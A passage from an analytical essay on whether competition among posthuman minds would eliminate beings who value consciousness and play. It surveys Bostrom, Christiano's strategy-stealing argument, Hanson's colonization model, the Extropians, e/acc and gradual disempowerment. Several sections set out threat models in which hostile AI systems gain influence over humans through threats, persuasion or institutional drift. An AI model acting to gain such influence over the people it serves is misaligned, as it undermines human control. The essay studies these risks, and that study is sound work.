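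Strict property rights might protect what eudaemonic agents owned at the start, though Bostrom doubts that the agents could hold it forever against stronger rivals. The agents might also settle some new territory, but faster rivals would eventually reach the rest first. Bostrom thinks this would be a disaster even if the eudaemonic agents kept their property, because the resources they lost out on might have supported better lives.

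### Does a shrinking share matter?

Eudaemonic agents can end up with a smaller share of the world's wealth and still be richer than before. Bostrom accepts later in his paper that property-owning robots without feelings could benefit them by increasing total resources. Suppose eudaemonic agents own 99 of the world's 100 units of wealth. If robots raise the total to 10,000 units and eudaemonic agents own 9 percent of it, they have 900 units, about nine times as much as before. They are worse off only compared with a future in which they would have ended up with more, for example by settling the galaxy themselves.

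For a utilitarian, missing that future would be an enormous loss, because the energy that ran the robots could have supported vast numbers of happy people. Assadi discusses this loss as "value erosion", a term the political scientist Allan Dafoe uses for the existential risk that competition might pose.

Other people hold what philosophers call a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody who exists. If robots settle an empty galaxy, the people who might have lived there never exist, so nobody has lost anything.

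Long-lived people might still lose something. Bostrom notes that uploads would not age and could keep backup copies in several places. An upload might therefore want fuel to keep running ten billion years from now, and robots might have burned it by then. But one upload could use only so much fuel, so this loss would be far smaller than the one a utilitarian would count. A person-affecting view also implies that if the last poets lived long, happy lives and chose to make no copies, their extinction would be worse for nobody. Bostrom's claim that both outcomes are disasters therefore needs the premise that it is bad when possible good lives never happen, which is a moral claim that doesn't follow from biology.

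### How fast the share shrinks

Let *F* be the number of fitness-maximizers, growing at a rate *g*, and *E* the number of eudaemonic agents, growing at the slower rate (1 − *c*)*g*. Here *c* is the fraction of their growth that eudaemonic agents give up for the sake of consciousness or play. If the numbers start at *E*₀ and *F*₀, then after a time *t*

*E*/*F* = (*E*₀/*F*₀) × e^(−*cgt*)

The ratio of eudaemonic agents to fitness-maximizers halves each time the fitness-maximizers double 1/*c* times. Suppose *c* is 0.1 and eudaemonic agents begin as 99 percent of the population. After the fitness-maximizers have doubled 100 times, the ratio has fallen from 99 to 99/1,024, so the eudaemonic share is about 9 percent. The number of eudaemonic agents has still grown by a factor of about 10^27. None of them need have lost anything, and they might not even notice that their share was falling.

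The same habit has a much higher *c* when income is near subsistence. Suppose an upload earns 110 units a year, costs 100 to run and saves the rest to pay for copies. If she spends 1 unit on poetry, she saves 9 instead of 10, so *c* is 0.1 although she has spent less than 1 percent of her income. If she earned 1,000 units, the same spending would reduce her savings from 900 to 899, and *c* would be about 0.001.

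But exponential growth can't go on forever, as *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) notes, so the share can fall this way for only a limited time. A one-kilogram computer that kept doubling would outweigh the Sun after about 101 doublings, and after 73 more it would have the mass of 10^22 suns, roughly as many stars as anyone could hope to reach. After all 174 doublings, the eudaemonic share would still be about 97 percent if *c* were 1 percent, but less than a tenth of a percent if *c* were 10 percent.

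Once all the resources were in use, one type could grow only by replacing the other. The ratio would keep falling in the same way if crowding slowed both types equally and new agents kept replacing old ones. It would stop falling if eudaemonic agents lived indefinitely and could defend their resources. Whether they would be outcompeted therefore depends on how large *c* is during the expansion and whether they could keep those resources afterwards.

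### Racing now and playing later

The formula assumes that eudaemonic agents spend resources on play throughout the competition, but they might postpone it. Assadi traces this objection to Carl Shulman, who made it in 2012, and to *Why might the future be good?* (2013) by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano argued that natural selection does not favour selfishness, because someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to survive, gather resources and resist attack as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself.

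Christiano thought that selection would instead favour patience. If two investors start with equal wealth and earn 5 percent a year, but one spends a fifth of that return while the other reinvests it all, the second will be about 14,000 times as rich as the first after a thousand years. This advantage is the same whether the patient investor is saving to build a cathedral or to make copies of himself.

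History has not looked much like this, and Christiano offers two explanations. First, animals mostly follow drives such as hunger rather than working backwards from distant goals, so evolution could make them spread only by giving them drives that led them to do so. Second, parents can't copy their values into their children, and a foundation meant to last has to hire staff who have values of their own. Machines that could plan far ahead and build successors with the same values would face neither obstacle.

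Bostrom's eudaemonic agents might use the same approach. An upload who loved string quartets could work without a break for a thousand years and then hire musicians. In the outsourcing scenario, she might not have to work at all. She could own a firm of unconscious modules that competed as hard as any other, store herself as a file, and instruct the modules to run her again once it was safe. During the race, *c* would be the price of storing one file. But she would have to trust the module that managed the firm.

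Shulman applied the argument to space. He imagined one civilization that wants to turn stars into homes for people with rich, happy lives, and another that only wants to spread. Both send out self-copying probes, which need to carry a great deal of information about navigation and engineering. An instruction to create happy lives on arrival might add a billionth to this information and slow the probe by a trillionth. Over ten billion light years, the first civilization's probes would fall a hundredth of a light year behind the other's.

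Shulman pointed out that the race can't last long enough for a tiny handicap to matter, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach and the probes would run out of destinations. Assadi mentions a further reason for hope. In tens of billions of years, the same expansion will cut groups of galaxies off from one another completely, and their inhabitants would then be safe from distant rivals.

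This is a good objection to the idea that eudaemonic agents must lose, but it applies only to unusual people. Christiano himself expects that preferences about what happens to oneself will die out, leaving preferences about what society looks like on the longest timescales. An ordinary music lover wants to hear music this week, while the agent who survives the competition cares more that there will be music in a billion years and is willing to do without it until then. Assadi is uncertain whether people would make that sacrifice.

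The race might also last too long. Bostrom foresaw that some eudaemonic agents might survive a struggle only by keeping their inclinations "perpetually suppressed". If it is always too early to spend resources on music, a patient music lover lives exactly as a fitness-maximizer does. Even if the race ended, everyone who lived during it would have lived the life of drudgery that Bostrom feared.

A commenter on *Why might the future be good?* worried that minds that plan far ahead and keep their values stable might be too inefficient, at least at first, to survive against other designs. Christiano replied that a competitor that can't reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it won some irreversible victory such as killing everyone else. He admitted that he had not addressed how values might change during the transition to machine intelligence, and put the chance that people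 would handle it between 50 and 90 percent. The commenter's worry seems reasonable, because the first modules to fill the market would probably be those that did the next job most cheaply, and an irreversible victory might take only a short time.

Patient people would also have to use the resources they gain well. Christiano suspects that altruists with only 1 percent of the world's resources would create most of its value. Even if he is right, a world that realized 1 percent of its potential is what Bostrom means by a lost opportunity. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a reply to Christiano, expresses doubt that people who share our values will have an outsized influence, or that they would make the future good even if they did.

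Forethought's 2025 essay *Convergence and Compromise* is less pessimistic about hitting a narrow target. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aimed at flight. Natural selection also produced flight more than once, but the engineers are the better comparison for eudaemonic life. Wings evolved because flying helped animals reproduce, and the worry is that consciousness and play might not help posthumans do so.

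### Stealing a rival's strategy

Christiano later generalized his argument with an idea from game theory. In games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If such a strategy existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use the strategy herself.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano supposed that AI systems with goals hostile to humans control 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 percent. In an argument he credited to Jessica Taylor, the humans could split into 99 equal groups, each copying whatever the AI systems did to gain influence. By symmetry, each group should expect to end up with as much influence as the AI systems, so humans would keep 99 percent. The humans would not need to know yet what they wanted, as long as they could later use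 their influence for anything. The same reasoning would apply if fitness-maximizers controlled the 1 percent instead.

Christiano wrote that the assumption "isn't really true" but thought it a useful approximation, and he listed eleven ways in which it could fail. Several of these would hurt eudaemonic agents in particular:

- **Threats.** A group that cares about nothing but its own expansion might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half. People who love the world can't credibly copy this.
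- **Fragility.** Humans need air, food and functioning ecosystems. Machines could threaten all three without putting themselves in the same danger, although they would depend on complicated infrastructure of their own.
- **Persuasion.** It may be easier to win converts to a simple ideal, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to a subtle mixture of friendship, art and humour.
- **Coordination.** Agents with simple, explicit goals may find it easier to merge into one efficient coalition.

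Another failure concerns spending. Suppose humans hold 99 percent of resources, spend nine-tenths of that on enjoying themselves and use the rest to influence the future, while AI systems use their entire 1 percent to influence it. The AI systems would then hold about 9 percent of the resources that shape the future. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage, because afterwards both sides' investments could grow at the same rate. He also suggests that a majority might recover the lost share, for example by taxing savers.

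Bostrom's eudaemonic agents are in a worse position than agents who spend only once, because they keep spending. Someone who spends nine-tenths of an inheritance at once and lets the rest grow will always have a tenth of what she would have had. Someone who instead spends a tenth of the interest every year reaches the same point by the time an untouched inheritance would have doubled 33 times, and keeps falling further behind. A very long holiday before the competition starts would therefore set eudaemonic agents back less, in the long run, than a short one every week during it.

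Christiano also points out that a large majority does not need to copy a dangerous minority, because the majority can stop it. But the majority would have to act together, whereas strategy-stealing was attractive because each group could protect itself.

### Burning the cosmic commons

Copying a rival's strategy protects a group's share of the total, but not the total itself. If every group has to waste most of what it finds to keep up, a patient agent could keep her whole share and still have very little to enjoy. Hanson suggested in *The Great Filter* that space colonists who travelled too slowly or lingered too long would become outnumbered, and later modelled this mathematically in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998).

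In the model, a "seed" lands at an "oasis", such as a star, builds a colony and eventually launches more seeds towards other oases. Nothing travels faster than light, and technology no longer improves. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so whoever arrives first keeps them. Colonists act independently and have different preferences, which they pass on to their descendants. They have been spreading for so many generations that selection has determined how those at the frontier behave.

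The number of a colony's seeds that reach the next oasis is

*G* = *R*(*T* − *x*/*v*) / (*C* × *A*)

Here *x* is the distance to the next oasis, *v* is the speed of the seeds, and *T* is the time from one landing to the next. *R* is the amount of resources a colony gathers in the time it has before launch, *T* − *x*/*v*. *C* is the amount of resources each seed requires, and *A* is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the journey. The colonists at the frontier are those whose choices make their average speed, *x*/*T*, as high as possible while keeping *G* at 1 or more.

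For example, suppose every colony can build 1,024 seeds in its first century, and then runs short of easy materials. Seeds travel at half the speed of light, and half of those still flying perish every ten light years. One lineage makes hops of 50 light years. Each colony then has 32 surviving seeds, and a generation takes 200 years, so the lineage advances a quarter of a light year per year. A second lineage makes hops of 100 light years. On average only one seed per colony survives, and a generation takes 300 years, but the lineage advances a third of a light year per year. After 3,000 years the first lineage is 750 light years from home and the second is 1,000, so the second reaches the empty oases first, although it loses 99.9 percent of the seeds it builds.

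Hanson proved that this waste is a general feature of a stable frontier, where on average exactly one seed from each oasis survives to start another colony. If more than one survived, some colonists could give up the surplus to go a little faster, and their descendants would become the new frontier.

The speed of light would make it even more tempting to waste energy. A probe has about 3.5 times as much kinetic energy at 99.9 percent of the speed of light as at 99 percent, but on a journey of 1,000 light years it arrives only about nine years earlier. A civilization that wanted to use its energy for pleasant lives would consider this a terrible use of it, but the extra speed might be worthwhile if the first to arrive kept the star.

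In Hanson's model, colonists are infinitely patient about investments whose returns keep up with the advancing wave, but they care less and less about anything that falls behind it. They place very little value on a concert hall beside a star that the wave passed long ago. Selection at the frontier therefore favours patience without favouring those who plan to stop and enjoy the result, so the model supports Christiano less than the colonists' patience might suggest.

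If colonists kept their ancestors' preferences, those who fell behind would keep trying to catch up instead of settling down. Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling, meaning whatever supports rapid growth, and leaves the "slow-burning trunks mostly untouched". Colonists would leave a resource-rich site when growth there slowed, and they would ignore projects with slow returns, such as collecting most of a star's light or extracting its matter. Much of the starlight and matter might therefore remain after the race, possibly with nobody left to use it.

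### Who would stay behind?

Wei Dai challenged this in a March 1998 mailing-list exchange, asking whether the pressure to go fast would apply only at the borders, leaving the interior of each region relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interior would stay untouched for long but said somebody would need to work out a model.

Ten years later, Hanson accepted much of the case for patience. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008) still describes a race at the frontier, but it notes that a lineage could stay competitive for a long time while occasionally diverting a tiny fraction of its resources to leaving settlers behind. Hanson thought this likely, and wrote that it would make regions far behind the frontier "lively and full" instead of dead and empty. The settlers could also keep their homes, because in this model a successful invasion between stars uses far more resources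 than the invader could gain. There might still be weapons that take few resources to use and destroy oases from a distance, but they would not let anyone take over the resources there.

Settlement would then depend on who chose to stay. If only 10 percent of frontier colonies belonged to eudaemonic lineages, but these left settlers at every oasis while the other 90 percent did so at one oasis in a hundred, eudaemonic agents would hold about 92 percent of the settled oases behind the frontier. Hanson says selection acts only weakly against leaving settlers, so settlers might spread for almost any reason, including a love of music.

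Fitness-maximizers could also leave settlers, however, and one that wanted as many descendants as possible surely would. Competition in the interior would then start again among the settlers. Hanson thought local selection might eventually favour some kinds of settler over others but did not try to work out which. His defensive advantage would help eudaemonic settlers a lot, since they could survive without matching their neighbours' growth. But it protects one oasis against another, so it would not help if the fitness-maximizers were already living at the same oasis.

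Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, took Hanson's model to predict that colonists would burn up the cosmic commons unless there were a singleton. This goes too far, because the prediction also depends on all the model's other assumptions. In 2008, Hanson estimated at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5 percent of our descendants a million years from now. That estimate justifies taking the race seriously, but not treating it as the default outcome.

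The assumption of many generations may be the most doubtful. If colonists crossed our galaxy, which is about 100,000 light years wide, in hops of 100 light years, the crossing would take 1,000 generations, and selection would have plenty of time to work. But Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argued that a single solar system has enough material and energy to launch a probe directly to every galaxy within reach, where each probe would copy itself to reach the stars. *Relativistic Colonization* accepts that spreading between galaxies is feasible but proposes a more efficient method.

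*Space races*, a later study of how fast a civilization could settle the universe, contrasts this approach with Hanson's. Long-range launches use limited resources and involve few generations, so selection has little chance to change the colonists. But the launches are not designed for speed, and rivals within the civilization might choose faster, more wasteful methods. If nobody did, the values of whoever launched the first probes would matter far more than later differences in growth rates.

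## Would unplanned order protect what we value?

The values of whoever launched the first probes would depend on the society they came from. In the 1990s Bostrom debated the future with people who thought nobody should plan that society. They called themselves Extropians, after "extropy", their word for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve.

Extropians were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome ageing and other human limits. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), a critical portrait by an AI researcher who knew several Extropians, reports that most of them also wanted little or no government. The movement began in 1988, when the philosopher Max More and a friend printed fifty copies of a magazine called *Extropy*. The movement gained a busy mailing list in 1991, and Bostrom and Hanson both posted on it.

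### Order without a planner

More (1991) made the movement's case for trusting unplanned order in *Order Without Orderers*, published in the magazine's seventh issue. The essay uses the economist Friedrich Hayek's distinction between constructed orders, which somebody designs, and spontaneous orders, which arise when many individuals follow rules. A car is a constructed order, while languages, living things and markets are spontaneous ones. Nobody designed English grammar, for example, and the language persists as one generation of speakers replaces another.

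Markets were More's main example. Suppose a drought ruins the wheat harvest in one country. The price of flour rises, and a baker a thousand miles away starts making more rye bread, although she has never heard of the drought. To get the same result, a planner would have to learn about the harvest, the baker's supplies and her customers' tastes, and then do the same for every other product. He could never collect some of this knowledge, because the baker can't put into words how she judges her dough. The rest would be out of date by the time he had it.

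More thought planning was sometimes better than spontaneous order. A writer has to plan a paper, and companies plan their own work inside a market. But he thought society as a whole should order itself, provided that people respected one another's property, including each person's ownership of herself. A market could survive some theft and interference, but too much would bring chaos. He concluded that governments should stop restricting people's experiments on themselves, and wanted to start by dismantling the US Food and Drug Administration. Seven years later, in *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) still argued that no group of experts could understand and control a whole economy.

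More also wrote that spontaneous orders have no purpose of their own. He counted this as a strength, because people can pursue any purpose within them. But it also means a market will supply music to customers who love it and, just as efficiently, supply fitness-maximizers with whatever helps them multiply. The shrinking RNA in Spiegelman's test tubes was a spontaneous order too. More's theory explains how such order can arise without a designer, but not why it would contain anything worthwhile.

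Some members of the mailing list had similar doubts. When More wrote in July 1996 that people found spontaneous order especially hard to grasp, Hanson replied that he had trouble grasping why it was central. Hanson's own work relies on markets, so he can't have meant that he distrusted them. The next day Goertzel objected to the claim that repeated competition tends to produce a good order. A society may settle into a state because many different paths lead there, but that doesn't make the state good, since a person's delusions can be just as persistent. He thought people had to decide what they meant by "better" and then steer towards it. In September More listed other uses of the idea, in computing, evolutionary theory and the study of the brain. These examples show that unplanned order is common, but Goertzel's objection was that it isn't necessarily good.

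The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Goertzel calls a hero of the movement, did not expect the new order to be good for people. He told an interviewer in 1993 that humans would be left behind "like the second stage of a rocket", and that only what remained in the long run mattered. Goertzel found this hard to reconcile with More's hope that posthumans would be benevolent.

### Would intelligence be enough?

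In December 1998 Yudkowsky gave the list a different reason not to steer the future. He held that morality is as objective as physics, that nobody yet knows what it requires, and that it is probably as strange as quantum mechanics. He therefore wanted to build superintelligent machines soon and leave moral questions to them. He argued that if something really was right, the same reasoning would bind the machines, so humans had no need to impose their own guesses. He admitted that there would be "a REAL problem" if morality did not bind them, but saw no way to find out except by trying.

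Bostrom answered that people already know some moral truths, such as that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. He thought people should wait a year if doing so would greatly improve everyone's chances of surviving. He also doubted that intelligence makes anyone good, since some very intelligent people are wicked and a mind might recognize what is right without wanting to do it. On 7 December Bostrom proposed giving a superintelligence a strong desire to follow a moral system that valued human survival, perhaps with a clause that let humans and their descendants democratically overrule its other laws. Yudkowsky had compared the coming change to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop, and Bostrom wanted to climb on while it was still moving slowly and get "into the driver's seat".

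Bostrom had the better argument. Even if moral truth exists and every superintelligence discovers it, those that made sacrifices to act on it might multiply more slowly than those that ignored it. Unsteered competition would then favour the second kind, unless all the strongest competitors cared about doing right. Yudkowsky later changed his mind and became a prominent advocate of the view that a superintelligence could have almost any goal.

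### Paying for what you value

A better case for laissez-faire, the policy of leaving markets alone, doesn't rely on wise machines. Bostrom frames it in terms of consumption and investment. Governments don't usually think they must tax investment to make people enjoy themselves, because people can decide how much to spend now and how much to save. Posthumans could likewise treat music and friendship as consumption, and unconscious modules as an investment that funds them.

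For example, an upload might own shares worth 2,000 units in firms that rent out modules. If the shares paid 10 percent a year and she cost 100 units a year to run, she would have 100 left to spend on string quartets and would never have to work. The more efficient the modules became, the more music she could afford. Her share of total wealth would shrink relative to that of owners who reinvested everything, but that would be her choice. A government that intervened on her behalf would have to decide which activities were worthwhile, and Hayek's argument suggests that she would know more about this than any official.

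To answer this case, Bostrom needs to show that people in a free market might not get even what they want. He gives three reasons: others might take their property, their preferences might change, and each might rely on others to pay for the far future.

### Theft by force and by law

If fitness-maximizers became very powerful, they might take eudaemonic agents' property in a coup or a series of small raids. They might also persuade governments to pass laws that favoured them. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expects they would lose more than they gained because they would be less productive.

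More's argument can't rule this out, because it assumes that people respect property. He left open whether protecting property requires a state, but he gave reasons to expect honesty. In computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, the most successful program, Tit for Tat, never cheated first, punished cheating and then forgave it. Such cooperation works best among players who expect to meet again, so More expected very long-lived people to cheat less, especially if computer networks made everyone's record easy to check.

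This works better among equals than between the strong and the weak. Suppose an upload earns 1 unit a year by trading with a neighbour, and could cheat him once for 10 units but lose the trade. She gains by cheating if she expects to live five more years, but not if she expects to live a thousand. Now suppose she could seize his whole estate, which yields 10 units a year, and he couldn't fight back. She would gain more from theft than from trade every year, so a longer life would make theft more tempting. Only other people could deter her, perhaps by refusing to trade with her, as More expected them to do with cheats. Eudaemonic agents would then depend on their neighbours' willingness to give up profitable business.

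Bostrom doesn't think eudaemonic agents would necessarily lose an open war. The two types would probably not fight as opposing blocs, and a eudaemonic agent might join the winning side early, on terms that nobody could later break. But the war would destroy lives and waste resources on weapons and guards.

Laws might be a greater danger than raids. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how institutions could turn against people without anyone planning it. They write about humans and AI systems, but their argument would apply to any group that the economy stopped needing:

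1. Economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well, partly because they could not function without people. Labour has received about 60 percent of US national income for over a century, and governments depend on citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
2. Competition would push firms and governments to replace people with AI, and those that refused would lose out to those that did not.
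3. Institutions that no longer needed people would have less reason to serve them. States that live on oil revenue already tend to be less responsive to their citizens.
4. Firms that gained from the change would use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades, and the new laws would make them richer still.

Kulveit and colleagues also warn that helping people in one area can weaken their position in another. For example, if the state supported everyone with taxes on AI, citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, where people stay rich but control less and less, from absolute disempowerment, where people struggle to meet basic needs. Bostrom's two senses of being outcompeted differ in a similar way.

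The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people without wages could still own capital, which AI could invest for them. Governments could also tax AI systems that earned more than they needed to keep running. If such systems received 80 of every 100 units of income, a 50 percent tax would raise the human share from 20 units to 60. The essay asks why the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would let themselves lose control if their AI systems were truthful and did what they wanted. It expects such systems to concentrate too much power in a few people rather than disempower everyone.

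Kulveit replied in the comments that both solutions depend on the state, since shares and taxes protect people only while a state enforces them. He also doubted that the people nominally in charge would keep real control. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, but the King has little say in how the government spends them. Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose power gradually and peacefully. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and later kings gave way partly because they knew the same could happen to them.

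People might also fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. People's expectations can change what happens. If depositors believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Fear of losing control to AI might similarly create a movement strong enough to prevent that loss, without any central plan. This is a good objection to any prediction that disempowerment is inevitable. But strikes and protests work largely because employers and governments need people, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken that need and to help governments stop protests before they start. Resistance would therefore be most effective early, when the danger was least obvious.

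Owning property would not protect a minority from being outvoted. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* imagines a small group of clear-sighted people who keep their share of the world's wealth by using the same methods as everyone else. If a vote decided how to use the stars, the group could still lose all of them. An upload with a secure income from shares would face the same danger from any government that could change who may own shares.

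### When preferences drift

Value drift is a gradual change in what agents or their descendants care about. Markets could not correct it, because they respond to what customers want now. If a population that loved music slowly lost interest in it, firms would supply less each year and nobody would complain.

Drift could do great damage even without selection. Suppose all uploads multiply at the same rate, but 1 percent of the eudaemonic ones lose their taste for everything except work each century. If nobody ever changed back, about 37 percent would still be eudaemonic after 10,000 years, but only one in 23,000 after 100,000 years. If half a percent of the others changed back each century, the eudaemonic share would settle at one third. Changes away from eudaemonia might well be more common than changes back. An upload who needs money has a reason to remove her love of music, and once it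 is gone she has no reason to pay to get it back.

Markets could offer some protection. Firms could act as the trusted overseers in Bostrom's safety pacts and reverse unwanted changes. A rich pianist could leave a fund that paid an income to any descendant who still played for pleasure. This private version of Bostrom's remedy would help those descendants multiply. But the values of the fund's managers might also drift, and the fund would grow more slowly than funds that reinvested everything.

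Extropians might not want to stop the drift. *The Extropian Principles* advocates perpetual self-transformation and choosing one's own values after reflection. If an upload thought carefully and gave up music for mathematics, More would presumably see no harm in it. This is a reasonable view of changes that people choose, but, as with safety pacts, the upload might approve each small step and still end up in a state she would never have chosen.

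Culture could also push everyone in the same direction. Kulveit and colleagues compare beliefs and customs to organisms that need human hosts. In the past, beliefs that ruined the people who held them tended to disappear with those people. Such beliefs might survive if AI systems could spread ideas among themselves.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* answers that people would still choose what to watch and read as long as they had most of the money. People who fell for harmful ideas would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who flourished. Kulveit replied that culture shapes what customers want, and that people who earn very little from anonymous posts can influence the opinions of billionaires. The essay's answer works for harms that make people less successful, such as addiction. It doesn't work for Bostrom's second scenario, where the most successful minds are those that have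 given up leisure, because copying them would speed up the drift.

### Who pays for the far future?

Bostrom's remaining reason for doubt applies even if nobody steals and nobody's values change. The survival of eudaemonic life may be a public good, meaning that everyone can benefit from it at once and nobody can withhold it from those who haven't paid. Lighthouses are a traditional example, because their light guides every ship that passes. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods.

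Suppose a million uploads each value the survival of eudaemonic life in the far future at 5 units, and a fund of a million units would secure it. If each gave 1 unit, each would be 4 units better off. But if the chance of survival rises in proportion to the fund, an upload's gift of 1 unit brings her a benefit of only 0.000005 units. She keeps the unit and hopes the others will give. The others reason the same way, so the fund gets nothing, although all of them wanted it to succeed. An upload who cared about the others as much as herself would give, because her unit produces 5 units of benefit across the whole group.

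More's general answer to such problems is to extend property rights. He wants the law to make polluters pay for the harm they do, and Goertzel reports that More often repeated a libertarian argument that air is dirty because nobody owns it. An owner of the air could charge the factories. But an owner can collect payment only by refusing something to people who don't pay. The owner of a planet full of musicians could charge visitors, but not a distant upload who was just glad that the planet existed.

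Conditional pledges might work better. Each upload could promise 1 unit, payable only if at least 900,000 others made the same promise, so no one would risk losing money on a failed fund. But an upload might still hold back, hoping that enough others would pledge without her. The organizers could require all one million uploads to take part, but then a single refusal could stop the plan.

The best reply is that most eudaemonic life might not need a fund. An upload who spends money on a quartet enjoys it herself, so she has a reason to pay. If she lives for a million years or leaves copies who share her tastes, she also helps eudaemonic life survive without anyone else having to pay. The free-rider problem would be serious if uploads became too poor to pay for their own enjoyment, or if they all put it off until a race was over. It would also matter for people who want eudaemonic life to spread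 far beyond their own descendants.

More also proposed property rights that would make parents responsible for the costs each child imposed on society, an idea that could be extended to uploads. A rule that charged uploads for the energy and matter their copies took from everyone else would slow the most prolific uploads. This would change the fitness function, as Bostrom wanted, but through property rights. However, nobody owns the distant stars yet, and somebody would have to set the charge and collect it from uploads who rejected the rule.

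### "The will of the universe"

A newer movement, "effective accelerationism" or e/acc, defends unsteered competition for reasons that have little to do with consent or property. An anonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Lonsdale, in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, identifies him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google's X laboratory and then founded the computing company Extropic.

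Two months later, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the movement's reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argue that physics favours arrangements of matter that are better at capturing and using up energy. They say life evolved because matter that copies itself does this well, and that intelligence and capitalism do it even better. They want people to follow this "will of the universe" and speed it up. They trust competition to find better ways of growing than any central authority could, because an authority's simple models can't predict a complex society.

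Effective accelerationists share Hayek's argument about knowledge, but their goal differs from More's. More defended markets because they let people pursue their own purposes, and *The Extropian Principles* says that Extropians don't pursue technology for its own sake. Someone who follows the will of the universe has a single purpose, growth, and would not object if growth required everyone to give up music. A reader's comment under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagines a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants to recycle her nutrients. Even if physics favours growth, people need some other reason to help it along.

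The notes also argue that a civilization should preserve variety, based on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. In their summary, average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more. But the theorem is about fitness, and selection tends to use up the variety that drives it. Suppose half of a population of uploads plays and grows by 1 percent a year, while the other half only works and grows by 3 percent. The average growth rate is 2 percent at first, and it approaches 3 percent as the players become a tiny minority. Fisher's theorem would describe this outcome, which is the one Bostrom feared.

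Beff Jezos and bayeslord value consciousness and write about carrying its light to the stars. They see "no need to worry" about unconscious higher intelligences, because they think these would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. If they are right, this rules out Bostrom's first scenario, though not his second. But their only support for the claim is the assumption that any sufficiently large and well-optimized intelligence becomes conscious, which is the point in dispute.

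The movement's advice on giving would make the free-rider problem worse. Mother Jones quotes a post in which Beff Jezos calls charity a waste, because charities don't sustain themselves and grow as corporations do, and recommends investing in start-ups instead. It also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's view that technological innovation in a market system is "inherently philanthropic". A fund to preserve eudaemonic life would be a charity of this kind, since it would spend money on minds that could not support themselves, and people who took this advice would not give to it. If unconscious minds competed better, economic growth would not reveal the mistake, because an economy without consciousness could grow even faster.

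## Why Bostrom thought only a singleton could steer evolution

Even if markets would not protect eudaemonic life, Bostrom denies that agents who play must disappear just because endless work makes an agent fitter. Evolutionary theory implies only that whatever multiplies fastest under the existing conditions will spread, and people create many of those conditions themselves. A town that gave a free house to every couple with five children would make large families fitter without changing anybody's genes.

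For the same reason, Bostrom thinks it would be misleading to describe a policy that favours eudaemonic agents as helping the weak. Strength depends partly on the rules. A fitness-maximizer that owns ten thousand computers is strong because courts protect its ownership of them, and different property laws would make it weaker. Societies have always affected who leaves descendants, and he suggests they might have to start doing so on purpose.

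### A ban or a tax

The simplest policy would be to ban whatever threatens eudaemonic life, such as outsourcing thought to unconscious modules, but this would waste a lot of computing because Bostrom's scenario assumes that outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many jobs. Suppose an upload needs 100 units of computing to do her accounts and another 100 to write her letters, while hired modules could do the accounts for 10 and the letters for 90. With no policy she would outsource both jobs and use 100 units in total, while under a ban she would need 200.

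Suppose the government charges 20 units for each outsourced job instead. Outsourcing the accounts would cost her 30 units, so she would still do it, but outsourcing the letters would cost 110, so she would write them herself. The work would take 110 units of computing, only 10 more than with no policy, and the government would have 20 units to spend on eudaemonic agents. Bostrom prefers a combination like this, where a tax on outsourcing funds a subsidy to eudaemonic agents.

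He says the tax should be high enough for eudaemonic agents to thrive, but gives no figures. A simple illustration shows how high that might be. Suppose eudaemonic agents own a share *s* of an economy's wealth, fitness-maximizers own the rest and grow at a rate *g*, and eudaemonic agents grow more slowly by a fraction *c*. If the government takes a fraction *t* of the fitness-maximizers' gains and gives it to the eudaemonic agents, both groups grow equally fast when

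(1 − *t*)*g* = (1 − *c*)*g* + *t*(1 − *s*)*g*/*s*

which simplifies to *t* = *cs*. If *c* is 0.1 and each group owns half the wealth, the tax is 5 percent. For example, if each group owns 50 units and *g* is 10 percent a year, the fitness-maximizers gain 5 units and the eudaemonic agents 4.5. The tax moves a quarter of a unit from one group to the other, and both end up with a gain of 4.75. A higher tax would make the eudaemonic share grow.

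Bostrom doesn't want to make every niche favour eudaemonic agents, because that would amount to eliminating all the others. Many non-eudaemonic agents would be harmless or useful, as many animals and plants are to people today. Robots that mined asteroids and sold uploads cheap metal would make eudaemonic life richer. They would become a danger if they started buying up the energy that uploads run on and gave back less than they took. Bostrom's concern is whether an agent reduces the total resources available to eudaemonic types.

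The subsidy would give fitness-maximizers a reason to pose as eudaemonic. An unconscious firm might learn to compose songs to collect money intended for people who love music. The tax would be easier to administer, since inspectors could see that a job had gone to a hired module without having to know whether the module felt anything. But before paying the subsidy, officials would still have to decide who was conscious and who played for the sake of playing.

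### Selection between powers

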